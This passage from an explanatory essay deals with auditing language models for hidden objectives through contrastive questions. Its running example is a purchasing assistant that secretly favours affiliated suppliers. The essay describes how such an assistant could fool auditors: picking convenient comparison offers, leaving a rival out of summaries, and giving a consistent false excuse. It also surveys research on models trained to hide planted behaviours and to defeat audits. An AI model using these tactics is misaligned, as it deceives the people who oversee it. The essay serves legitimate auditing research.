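3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. A statistical test compares the flips in each direction, with a stricter threshold the more factors there are.
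5. Another model checks the reasoning wherever the decision flipped, and discards the factor if more than 30% of those responses cite it.

The researchers applied this to seven models and three tasks. Each row of the table gives one effect they found, measured as the difference in acceptance rates between the two versions.

| Task | Factor that helped | Model | Effect in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
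| Hiring | Spanish language ability | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Loans | Proficient English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 |
| University admission | Female applicant | QwQ-32B | 6.0 |

The job description didn't mention Spanish. Nobody had to suspect these factors in advance, so the method can help find preferences that no auditor thinks to test. But it can find only the factors that the proposing model suggests. If the offers named the suppliers but never stated who owned them, that model might not suggest affiliation.

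Some of the effects could have other causes. Rewriting an application to change one thing can change others. A filter for this removed 42% of the proposed factors but won't have caught every case. A formal tone might also be a legitimate consideration that the model didn't mention.

The fifth step also has a gap, because a response that dismisses a factor as irrelevant counts as mentioning it. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote about applicants' demographics, and in loan cases it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method would therefore discard affiliation if the purchasing assistant favoured affiliated suppliers but regularly wrote that affiliation played no part. An auditor would want to keep those cases, so she should count denials separately from admissions.

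Arcuschin and colleagues treat an omission as a problem for oversight whether or not it is deliberate. The effects in the table don't show whether the omissions were deliberate, and nobody asked the models directly whether Spanish or religion had influenced them.

### Training models to report their reasons

If the problem is inability, training might help. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences and checked whether the models could describe them. The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five features, such as ceiling height. The models trained on 50 choices by each character and never saw the weights.

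The researchers then estimated the weights behind the models' new choices and separately asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature. The table shows the correlation between the models' reports and the estimates, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, guessing the new weights | .10 | −.01 |
| After training on choices | .54 | .50 |
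| After further training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

In the third row, the models described characters whose weights had not appeared in the training on reports. The last two rows are more relevant to an audit because they concern preferences the models already had. But a correlation of .71 leaves about half of the variation in the weights unexplained. The question also named the features, so the models did not have to identify any themselves. An auditor who asked the purchasing assistant to weigh price and quality would get two numbers and no information about affiliation.

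Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training on choices might also have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later retrieved without monitoring its decisions. Such a report could be accurate at first and become outdated if further training changed the choices but not the stored fact. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between modelling oneself and introspecting. It cites earlier tests in which models did only marginally better than chance at predicting which of two decision rules they would use when both fitted the situation equally well.

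In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on the results of experiments. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B". A copy of the model then predicted whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be. Without training, the copy got both right 8.9% of the time and hardly ever predicted a change, although about half of the answers changed. With training, it got both right 83.4% of the time. A Llama model of the same size, trained to explain Qwen, reached only 58.1%.

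The Llama comparison suggests that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. But the original Qwen model stayed fixed while its copy learned to explain it, so the copy wasn't quite explaining itself. Li and colleagues also warn that people may rely too much on such reports, and recommend checking them with experiments when the stakes are high.

Training can also produce correct reports that don't depend on the internal state they are supposed to describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this *causal bypass*. Its remedy worked at new positions in a text, but not for neurons or layers left out of the training.

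In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to be more open in the reasoning they write before answering. They added cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict what the first would have answered without the cue. A model could still follow the professor, as long as its reasoning made this clear and didn't claim an influence that wasn't there.

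The score for how well the second model detected a cue's influence, which gives equal weight to catching real cases and avoiding false alarms, rose by about 35 points. On ordinary related questions without cues, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The training also did not carry over from cues that favour an answer to cues that count against one. This matters for contrastive answers, because an assistant trained to admit that affiliation counted for A might still not admit that a lack of affiliation counted against B.

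All these methods require training examples in which the influences on each decision are already known. An auditor who already knew whether affiliation influenced the decisions would not need to ask the model. Training can help her only if it carries over to factors that nobody has tested, and the evidence that it does is mixed.

### Noticing an influence and disclosing it

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, separated detecting an influence on a model's answer from checking whether the model mentions it. To detect an influence, they inserted a word or phrase into a question and recorded whether the answer changed. In their example, the model must say why Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. It might answer "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" if the question says that Jordan *secretly* stayed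 late. A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the secrecy.

Each model's score is the correlation between whether an insertion changed its answer and whether its explanation mentioned the insertion. A model scores zero if it always mentions insertions or never mentions them.

The researchers first trained two models with eight billion parameters to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the truth rose from near zero to more than 0.66. But when the models explained their decisions, they still struggled to mention the influences they had learned to detect. A second method fixed this by rewarding explanations for mentioning an insertion exactly when it had mattered. The explanation score rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a type of question not included in training.

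The first result shows that a model can leave out an influence it is able to detect. That isn't necessarily concealment, since the yes-or-no training did not target the models' explanations. An auditor may therefore get a correct answer to "would you have chosen B if A had not been affiliated?" but not to "why A rather than B?", though she can ask the first question only about factors she already suspects. Disclosure also transferred poorly between kinds of insertion. Training on random words made Llama somewhat better at mentioning a user's stated opinion, but training on opinions did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer either way.

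Few of these experiments involve a model with a reason to hide anything. The closest is by Arcuschin and colleagues, who instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain factors and, in half of the 80 cases, to keep this out of its reasoning. Their search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and identified the direction of each. It missed the other six because the checking model wrongly classified related words in ordinary financial reasoning as disclosure of the bias. An instruction in the prompt is probably easier to detect than a preference that came from training, especially if the model has also learned not to disclose it.

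The successes with training show that models can learn to report influences when nothing opposes it, so inability may become a less convincing explanation for a model's failure to report them. But these results leave open whether a model with a hidden objective would use the ability.

An auditor could use control questions to help tell whether the purchasing assistant is concealing an effect or is unable to report it. She would first measure how much several harmless factors, such as delivery time or warranty length, affect the assistant's choices, and pick some whose effect is about as large as that of affiliation. Then she would ask about these factors and affiliation in the same words. If the assistant reports none of the effects correctly, it probably can't. If it describes the harmless ones accurately and denies only the effect of affiliation, concealment becomes more likely. She still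 could not be certain, because the assistant's training may have included many examples of buyers discussing delivery times and almost none of buyers discussing who owns a supplier.

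## How the choice of foil can be manipulated

An assistant can hide the effect of affiliation without denying it. When the auditor asks only "why A?", the assistant can choose C as the foil and reply that A is cheaper and better. This is true, and it fully explains the choice of A over C because both are affiliated. Comparing A with D, a weak offer, would hide the effect almost as well.

Someone can influence the comparison at four points: the assistant's guess at the foil, the selection of offers that the auditor sees, the wording of the question, and the developer's choice of explanation tool.

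### A foil that is easy to answer

Besch and Gerstenberg suspect that explainers prefer foils they can explain, but their experiment couldn't test this because participants interpreted a stranger's question without having to answer it. If language models share this preference, it could keep an objective hidden even without any plan to deceive. An assistant whose training discouraged it from mentioning affiliation might choose C or D as the foil because it has good answers ready for those but not for B.

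Besch and Gerstenberg also cite research by Kominsky and Phillips, which found that people's explanations favour alternatives that conform to norms, and so focus on what should have happened. An assistant with this habit would pick B, the supplier that should have won on price and quality, as the foil. If it keeps passing over the offer that should have won, the auditor has a reason to ask about that offer.

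She might not notice the substitution, though. Rogers and Norton, in *The Artful Dodger*, studied speakers who avoid a question by answering a different one. In one experiment, described in Harvard Magazine's *Todd Rogers studies how people dodge questions without being detected* (2012), they attached the same recorded answer about universal healthcare to three different questions. Listeners could miss the dodge when the answer suited a question similar to the one asked, and those who missed it thought no worse of the speaker. Listeners also rated a fluent answer to a similar question above a halting answer to the one asked, which is worrying because language models are nearly always fluent.

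Rogers and Norton attribute this to listeners usually judging whether they like the speaker rather than whether the speaker has answered. An auditor is at least looking for evasions, but if she asked only "why A?", her question contains no foil to check the answer against.

### Which offers the auditor sees

Suppose the assistant also writes the summary of offers that the company's staff read, and leaves B out. A is then the cheapest and best supplier listed. Nobody is surprised that it won, so perhaps nobody asks why, and anyone who does will ask why A was chosen rather than C or D. As long as nobody finds out about B, the assistant can answer every question honestly and in full.

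*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a similar problem in lending. A lender that refuses an applicant could have offered her a loan at various interest rates, so it has to choose which of these offers to compare with the refusal. It could choose the rate it thinks right for her or the one that brings it the most profit. It might then tell her that a higher income would have got her a loan, without mentioning that this loan carries a high rate. If she wants only a cheap loan, she doesn't learn how to get one and may conclude that no cheaper loan exists.

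Adding poor alternatives can have much the same effect as removing good ones. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment, the foils accidentally made the system's wrong recommendations look better than they were. A developer could do this deliberately by filling the summary with offers like D.

### Loaded questions

The person asking can also distort the comparison. A supplier that lost the order might ask why the assistant chose A rather than C, "which was cheaper", even though C was not cheaper. The assistant should correct this false premise. If it accepts the premise instead, it will have to invent a reason for ignoring a price advantage that C never had, and the supplier can then show the exchange to others as evidence of bias.

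An auditor can manipulate the choice of foil by accident. The question "Why did you favour your developer's affiliate over B?" presupposes the favouritism she is trying to detect, and an assistant that tends to agree with its users may admit to it whether or not affiliation made a difference. She can test for this by asking an equally loaded question about something that her earlier experiments showed to be irrelevant, such as warranty length. If the assistant also admits to favouring long warranties, its admission about affiliation is very weak evidence.

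Some loaded questions help the assistant hide an objective. "Did A's price or its quality decide the matter?" excludes affiliation as an answer unless the assistant rejects the question. "Why A rather than B, given B's delivery problems?" supplies an excuse that the assistant only has to agree with. A developer who writes the standard questions for an audit could build in such premises without telling the model anything. Asking "why A rather than B?" is safer because it leaves the assistant to supply its own reasons.

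### Choosing the reference group

Many explanation tools compare a case with a group of other cases instead of a single foil. Merrick and Taly (2019) showed in *The Explanation Game* how much the result depends on that group. They studied *Shapley values*, a game-theory method for dividing a total among the things that jointly produced it.

With a single reference case, the method starts from that case and replaces its features one at a time with those of the case being explained. It measures how much each replacement changes the model's score, then averages each feature's change over every possible order. These averages always add up to f(x) − f(r), the model's score for the case being explained minus its score for the reference. With a group of references, the method averages the single-reference results.

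The scores in the purchasing example are plain sums, so the order of replacement makes no difference. The table shows explanations of A's score relative to three possible groups.

| Reference group | Price | Quality | Affiliation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliated rivals (C) | +0.05 | +0.04 | 0 | +0.09 |
| All rivals (B, C and D) | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.29 |
| Unaffiliated rivals (B and D) | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.30 | +0.39 |

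The rows are all correct apart from rounding, but a developer who preferred not to discuss affiliation would choose the first row. It could defend that choice by arguing that one should compare like with like.

The price column has a different problem. On average, A's price counts slightly in its favour against the unaffiliated rivals, but this combines −0.10 against B with +0.15 against D, so the average hides the fact that B was cheaper. Merrick and Taly found a real case of this in a model that predicts bicycle rentals. The hour of the day seemed to have hardly any influence on one prediction on average, but it had the largest influence of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, sometimes raising the prediction and sometimes lowering it.

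Merrick and Taly explained why a model had rejected a loan application from someone with a high income. When they compared the application with all others, the person's income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio had contributed almost nothing to the rejection, but all three had counted against the person when they compared it with only the accepted applications. They conclude that the person receiving the explanation should deliberately choose which applications to compare against, and that software should not treat this choice as a technical setting.

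Some versions of the method attribute part of one feature's effect to another. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal firm whose model recommends every man and no woman. Most of the male applicants are good at lifting, and none of the women are. One popular version fills in missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones. It gives lifting ability as much credit as sex, although the model doesn't use lifting ability. In the earlier example of affiliated suppliers that share a warehouse, this version could attribute half of affiliation's effect to the warehouse.

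Existing law leaves the choice of foil open. American lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal, in practice no more than four. According to Barocas and colleagues, the official guidance suggests two ways to find these reasons: the lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just qualified, or furthest below all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons, and Barocas and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether lenders use either.

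### Choosing the method and the model

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish two settings for explanations in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. In a cooperative setting, such as engineers debugging their own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial setting, such as a bank answering a customer who suspects discrimination, the provider wants an explanation that nobody can contest. They argue that the provider usually has enough freedom to find one without lying.

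This freedom comes partly from the number of available explanations. Four standard methods, applied to the same prediction by the same model, produced markedly different results about which features had mattered. On a set of German credit records with 20 features, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

The provider also chooses the model, and can influence future explanations by choosing between similarly accurate models. On a set of medical records, two models gave the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their explanations could differ a lot even when the predictions matched. On another dataset, one model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a second model with a similarly low error rate had none.

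In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models to mislead an auditor who checks whether groups such as men and women would need equally large changes to get a favourable decision. The models passed this check with little loss of accuracy. But after a slight alteration to the favoured group's data, the auditor's search for counterfactuals found changes for that group that were smaller by a factor of about two on credit data and up to 20 on crime data.

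Slack and colleagues found that adding random noise at the start of the search reduced the advantage on the crime data from a factor of 20 to 1.2, but the model trained against that search was right only 75% of the time, instead of about 81%. Using fewer features or a smaller model also helped. The attack assumes that the model's owner knows which search method the auditor will use, so the auditor has a reason to keep it secret. They left open whether the attack would still work if the owner didn't know the method.

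A provider can also choose which explanation to give without changing the model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* gives the example of Alice, who learns that she would have got a loan with a higher income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said that it preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by its own rule it should have given her the second explanation, which needs only one change.

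It could have avoided the contradiction by choosing the rule after seeing the candidate counterfactuals. In one of the paper's examples, the standard rule "fewest changes" selects a counterfactual that alters the applicant's gender, while "smallest overall distance", also a standard rule, selects one that alters income, age and type of employment instead.

The paper also tests how easily an auditor would detect Bob, the provider who secretly avoids counterfactuals that change certain personal features. If he claims to minimise the number of changes, the auditor finds nothing wrong in the first ten cases. In eight of the first 100, however, Bob passed over a counterfactual with fewer changes.

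That check requires the provider's full procedure, including the *seeds* that fix its random choices, because random variation between runs can otherwise hide the selection. The researchers ran the search many times with different seeds, with and without the forbidden features. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the search that avoided those features found explanations with fewer changes on average, so the selected explanations looked better than the unselected ones.

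The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a more general limit. Under natural assumptions about an explanation method, someone can construct data and models for which the method cannot distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. The review adds that this limits what audits using such methods can guarantee but does not make them useless in practice.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query a system should ignore its explanations and test its decisions directly. This is good advice for an auditor who already suspects affiliation, since she will learn more from her matched offers than from any explanation the developer gives. But she can only test factors she thinks of, and an explanation may mention one she hadn't considered. An explanation that cites affiliation is also informative, because the developer has little reason to make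 that up, but she should discount explanations that leave affiliation out.

### Taking the foil out of the system's hands

The simplest countermeasure is for the auditor to state the foil. "Why A rather than B?" rules out C and D as foils, and she can check that the answer is about B. Rogers and Norton found that listeners were better at detecting a dodge when the question stayed visible during the answer, so she should keep the question next to the reply. But stating the foil doesn't stop the assistant from citing a false reason, and she can't name B as the foil if she has never heard of it.

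She should therefore take her foils from a list that the assistant did not make. If suppliers email their offers to the company, she can use the mailbox, unless the assistant also decides which suppliers to invite. In that case, an assistant that favours affiliates could invite only A, C and some weak competitors, and the mailbox would contain only their offers. The auditor would then have to take her foils from suppliers who bid in earlier years or from a trade directory.

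She could also draw foils at random. Besch and Gerstenberg mention earlier research showing that the first options people think of tend to be good and similar to one another. An auditor inventing her own foils might therefore keep returning to the same few strong competitors, and a random draw would give her others. It also prevents anyone from steering her towards a convenient foil, provided she makes the draw herself after the assistant has committed to its recommendation. A developer that runs the draw can repeat it until C comes up, which is why the cherry-picking study recommends fixing the random seeds in advance.

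Random foils are inefficient, however. If the assistant gives only enough reasons to justify its choice, B is the only one of the three rivals that forces it to mention affiliation or lie. If one foil in three is revealing on every order, the auditor needs eight random questions for a 95% chance of asking about at least one revealing foil. If only one in 20 is revealing, she needs 59. If she can score the offers on the declared criteria, she can ask directly about any rival that should have beaten A. Random foils are more useful for finding influences that she doesn't yet suspect.

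### Checking that the answers add up

An auditor who asks about several foils can also compare the answers with one another. If the assistant scores each supplier by a sum, then the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C must equal the difference between A and C. This has to hold for every term as well as for the total. The true terms in the purchasing example pass:

| Comparison | Price | Quality | Affiliation | Total |
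| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A minus B | −0.10 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| B minus C | +0.15 | +0.04 | −0.30 | −0.11 |
| Sum of these two | +0.05 | +0.04 | 0 | +0.09 |
| A minus C | +0.05 | +0.04 | 0 | +0.09 |

Now suppose the assistant makes up a new excuse each time. It says that A beat B because A has a better delivery record, and that C ranked above B because C has better after-sales service. When asked about A and C, it gives the true answer.

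| Comparison | Price | Quality | Delivery | Service | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A minus B | −0.10 | 0 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.20 |
| B minus C | +0.15 | +0.04 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.11 |
| Sum of these two | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.30 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| A minus C | +0.05 | +0.04 | 0 | 0 | +0.09 |

The totals still agree, but the delivery and service terms don't. If A's delivery record is better than B's, and B's is the same as C's, then A's must also be better than C's. The auditor can therefore tell that the assistant's explanations are inconsistent without knowing any of the actual delivery records.

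The assistant can pass the check by using the same excuse every time. It could call the affiliation bonus "supply security" and credit every affiliated supplier with 0.30 of it. Its answers would then match the first of these two tables, except for one column heading. Supply security sounds like a respectable reason to prefer a supplier, and an outsider can't easily measure it.

No refinement of the arithmetic will catch this. If each supplier X has a fixed amount t(X) of some merit, then

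(t(A) − t(B)) + (t(B) − t(C)) = t(A) − t(C)

whatever the merit is called and whether or not it exists. The reverse is also true. If the answers pass for every set of three suppliers, one can set C's amount to zero, give every other supplier the term from its comparison with C, and reproduce all the answers. Passing therefore shows that the assistant's answers fit a single table of scores. It doesn't show that the column headings are right. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a similar complaint about neural networks assembled from named parts, in which a part's behaviour may not match its name.

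The auditor can still investigate a lie if it is consistent. She can ask about more suppliers, fill in the supply security column, and compare it with a list of who owns whom. If every affiliated supplier has 0.30 and every other supplier has none, she can submit the same offer twice, changing only the ownership, and see whether its supply security changes.

The assistant might obscure the pattern by splitting the bonus between two vague merits, neither of them closely correlated with ownership. But if the totals and the price and quality terms are correct, the remaining terms must still add up to the affiliation bonus. The auditor should therefore add up all the terms she can't verify before comparing them with ownership. She can check the price and quality terms by finding flip points between unaffiliated suppliers.

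An honest explanation can also fail the check. Suppose affiliation doubles the weight on quality instead of adding a bonus. Shapley values then give these terms:

| Comparison | Price | Quality | Affiliation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A minus B | −0.10 | 0 | +0.28 | +0.18 |
| B minus C | +0.15 | +0.06 | −0.26 | −0.05 |
| Sum of these two | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| A minus C | +0.05 | +0.08 | 0 | +0.13 |

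B's advantage over C in quality is worth 0.04 to an unaffiliated supplier and 0.08 to an affiliated one. Since B is unaffiliated and C is affiliated, the method takes the average, 0.06. A and C are both affiliated, so the same advantage in quality counts for the full 0.08. Neither comparison involves a false statement, and the totals still match.

Small mismatches between terms may therefore come from interactions like this one. Language models also make unintentional errors when reporting their own weights, as the experiments on self-reports showed, and these could make the totals inconsistent. A large term that appears for one foil and disappears for the next, as the delivery record did, is harder to explain in either of these ways.

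### When selection becomes deception

A developer could reply that every useful explanation leaves things out. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) accepts that a decision has many possible counterfactual explanations and holds that their relevance depends on the case. It suggests that a varied set is often more informative than the closest one alone. Barocas and colleagues grant that someone shown a lender's complete model might find it overwhelming and prefer a short explanation.

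Faithful explanations can also disagree for innocent reasons. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) list several in *Why do explanations fail?*, including random sampling and different settings of the same method, but they note that a self-interested provider can exploit the disagreement. An assistant that compares A with C may have chosen C simply because it was the runner-up.

So the reply is right that choosing a foil is part of explaining. The choice becomes deceptive when it depends on what the explainer would rather not reveal, but a single answer seldom shows whether it does. Suppose one assistant always compares the winner with the runner-up, while another does so only when the runner-up is affiliated and otherwise chooses a weaker supplier from further down the list. Both would compare A with C when explaining the order that A won, so that answer would not show which rule the assistant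 was following.

The auditor can tell the two assistants apart by giving each one pairs of orders that differ only in who owns the runner-up. She has to make that supplier's offer good enough to come second with or without the bonus, since otherwise changing the owner would also change the ranking. The first assistant will use the same foil in both orders, and the second will switch foils.

A fixed rule can also be deceptive if the developer adopted it because it hides something. In the cherry-picking study, an explanation counts as cherry-picked only if the provider's true rule would have ranked another explanation higher. A provider that always uses the runner-up as the foil is therefore not cherry-picking, even if affiliated suppliers usually come second. This is a reason for the auditor or a regulator to set the rule before anyone has seen the explanations.

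It also matters whether the assistant names its foil. If it says "A is cheaper and better than C", the auditor knows which options it compared and can ask about B next. If it then admits that affiliation decided its choice of A over B, choosing C as the foil has delayed her by only one question. If it just says "A is cheaper and better", it could still be comparing A only with C, but she would naturally think A was cheaper and better than all the other options, even though B was cheaper than A.

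## Results from auditing models with planted objectives

An auditor who investigates the purchasing assistant can't check her conclusion against a known answer. If she finds nothing, the assistant may have no hidden objective, or she may have missed one. Researchers avoid this problem by training an objective into a model and asking someone who doesn't know the objective to find it. Since they know what they planted, they can score the audit. Such models are called *model organisms*.

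Three of four human teams found the planted objective in an early exercise of this kind by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. People who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise, so *AuditBench* uses a language model as the investigator.

### An investigator with ten guesses

AuditBench's main collection contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Each behaviour has four versions because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. Some behaviours, like flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts, like favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The behaviour closest to the purchasing assistant's favouritism is a subtle bias towards self-promotion.

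The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if another model judges that at least one guess describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
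| Unusual ways of prompting the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second model generating many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Changes to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Allowing ten guesses makes the test easier, especially for behaviours as common as flattery. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so these figures don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

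Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the other half from conversations demonstrating it. On the document-trained models, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models not to confess. One method had the model imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, while the other also penalised answers that confessed. Averaged over all tools, success was 51.3% for document-trained models that had only imitated, but 22.2% for demonstration-trained models that had also been penalised. On this last group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The 58.0% therefore depends partly on which models the researchers included.

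A tool could also produce good evidence without helping the investigator, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*. Sometimes the investigator ignored the tool, as it did with one of the unusual prompting methods in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. After reading summaries of the earlier audit, it asked the model roughly a third as many questions as it otherwise would have, and often used them to check for things the summaries had suggested, such as self-preservation. It could also misread correct evidence. The summaries directly described how one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator took this for sycophancy.

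AuditBench did not test contrastive questioning. The investigator could ask "why A rather than B?" in ordinary chat, but none of the 13 sets of tools was built around naming a foil, and AuditBench did not score such questions separately.

One of the cases suggests where a contrast could help. A model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through chat. When a tool brought up users who said they worked at Anthropic, the investigator compared how the model treated users from different AI companies, and it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. The tool's output suggested which factor to vary, and the comparison confirmed that this factor affected the model's behavior. The purchasing auditor would likewise need a clue about ownership before matched offers could help her.

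In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that fixed black-box tests never detected a planted loyalty unless the auditor knew whom it served. Substituting other beneficiaries gave a clear contrast only when the auditor also knew what activated the loyalty. This case can't show whether asking the model for reasons would have helped, because the auditor compared its behaviour, not its explanations.

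### Asking planted models why

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a scored test of why-questions. It trained 720 small models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a particular car, from ten features of each case. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the features. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite a false rule with none of the right features. An agent then saw a model's decisions on ten cases and had to predict that model's decisions on others.

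The models could answer only yes or no, so asking why a model said yes meant asking why it said yes rather than no. An agent that read truthful explanations did at least as well as agents with any of the tools for examining the model's internals. When the explanations were missing or false, the best of those tools improved accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and most gave no reliable benefit.

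One of the tools that did help uses contrastive attribution, as in Yin and Neubig's work on predicted words, to estimate how each feature affects the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no". Many of the unsuccessful tools mostly picked up which features a case had, not which ones had decided it. So a contrast computed from a model's internals can reveal something about a planted rule that the model misreports, though in this test it didn't reveal much. The test was also easier than a real audit because the agent always had the full list of features.

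An auditor could also question a different model that has learned from the suspect one. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained fresh copies of Llama on ordinary chat answers written by AuditBench's document-trained models. They then put questions to both, such as what made the model different from other AI assistants, under three instructions that encouraged disclosure to different degrees. The original models that had only imitated discreet answers confessed 4%, 7% and 22% of the time, and their students 16%, 40% and 65%. (The students' figures come from whichever stage of training produced the most confessions.)

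Students of a model with nothing planted hardly ever confessed to 12 of the 14 behaviours, so the method doesn't produce confessions indiscriminately. But it worked poorly when the student was a smaller Llama model, and it did little for most of the models that had been penalised for confessing. Their students confessed 7% of the time on average under the most encouraging instruction, though they confessed to one behaviour 38% of the time. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the penalties had damaged those models' knowledge of their own behaviour, leaving their students little to learn. The researchers asked only general questions, so it's unclear whether a student of the purchasing assistant would give a more honest answer to "why A rather than B?"

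### Another model as the comparison

The purchasing auditor could give the same offers to assistants from several developers. If only one developer's assistant keeps choosing that developer's affiliates, she has a reason to investigate it. Asking why the assistants chose differently is one of Miller's bi-factual questions, because the foil is an offer another assistant actually chose, not just one the audited assistant turned down.

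Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a statistical test that needs only black-box access. They ask a target model and several baseline models the same questions and measure how far the target's answers lie from the others. One measure converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averages the distances between lists. For the other, a judge model rates each answer for things like evasiveness, and the target's deviation on a question is

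target's rating − median rating of the baselines

Eight models were asked 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 deviated significantly from the rest when accessed through its developer's own service, but not when hosted by Amazon. On 100 questions about sensitive American politics, the two versions of DeepSeek-R1 were nearly indistinguishable, and neither stood out from the other models. Meta's chatbot likewise deviated on questions about Meta, but the open version of the Llama model behind it did not.

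The pairs of versions are the most informative part because they are closely matched. If two services run nominally the same model and only one is evasive, the cause is probably how the company has adjusted or filtered its own service. The change of topic is a second control, since a model that simply wrote in an unusual style would stand out on American politics too.

To check the method on a known case, Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained a small Llama model on mixtures of DeepSeek's answers to the China questions and another model's answers. The measured deviation rose with DeepSeek's share of the mixture. This shows that the test responds to evasiveness on a topic the auditor has already chosen. They say the test is meant to confirm a suspicion, not to search for new ones. They add that most of their baselines were Western and that others could have given a different result.

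Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, make the comparison inside the models. They start with a panel of four models and learn a shared dictionary of *features*, which are patterns in the activations that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic. To audit a fifth model, they reconstruct its activations as well as they can from the panel's features and subtract the result:

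residual = target's activations − reconstruction from the panel

They then learn a second dictionary from the residual alone. What the target shares with the panel should mostly cancel out, as shared factors do when one supplier's score is subtracted from another's.

Researchers planted three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six test runs. On the Mistral model, the best match ranked twelfth in a dictionary learned from the target alone and ninth in one learned jointly from two models. Suppressing the top few residual features stopped the planted behaviour completely, and unrelated answers remained free of it.

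These results are impressive, but the problem was easy. The models displayed their objectives whenever the topic came up, and the ranking compared conversations that displayed the objective with conversations that did not. An auditor who already had such conversations could find the objective by reading them. The method would be more valuable if it could find an objective that nobody has seen in the output. Wu and Che tried something closer to this with the ordinary Qwen model, and found a group of residual features associated with law-and-order framing of political questions. However, they had still chosen politics as the topic, and they caution that the finding is relative to their panel of Western-trained models.

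Both methods miss anything the audited model shares with all the reference models. Comparing it with assistants that also favour affiliates would not reveal that favouritism, just as asking "why A rather than C?" does not reveal the role of affiliation when both are affiliated. Assistants from different companies could share a bias if they were built on the same developer's model. The auditor therefore needs an unaffiliated foil and at least one reference model that is unlikely to share the suspected objective.

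A clear difference between two models' choices doesn't explain either choice. If a second assistant picks B from the same offers, that assistant may weigh price more heavily or may have misread a delivery date. The auditor would still have to change who owns A and see whether the first assistant's recommendation changes.

### The hidden item among decoys

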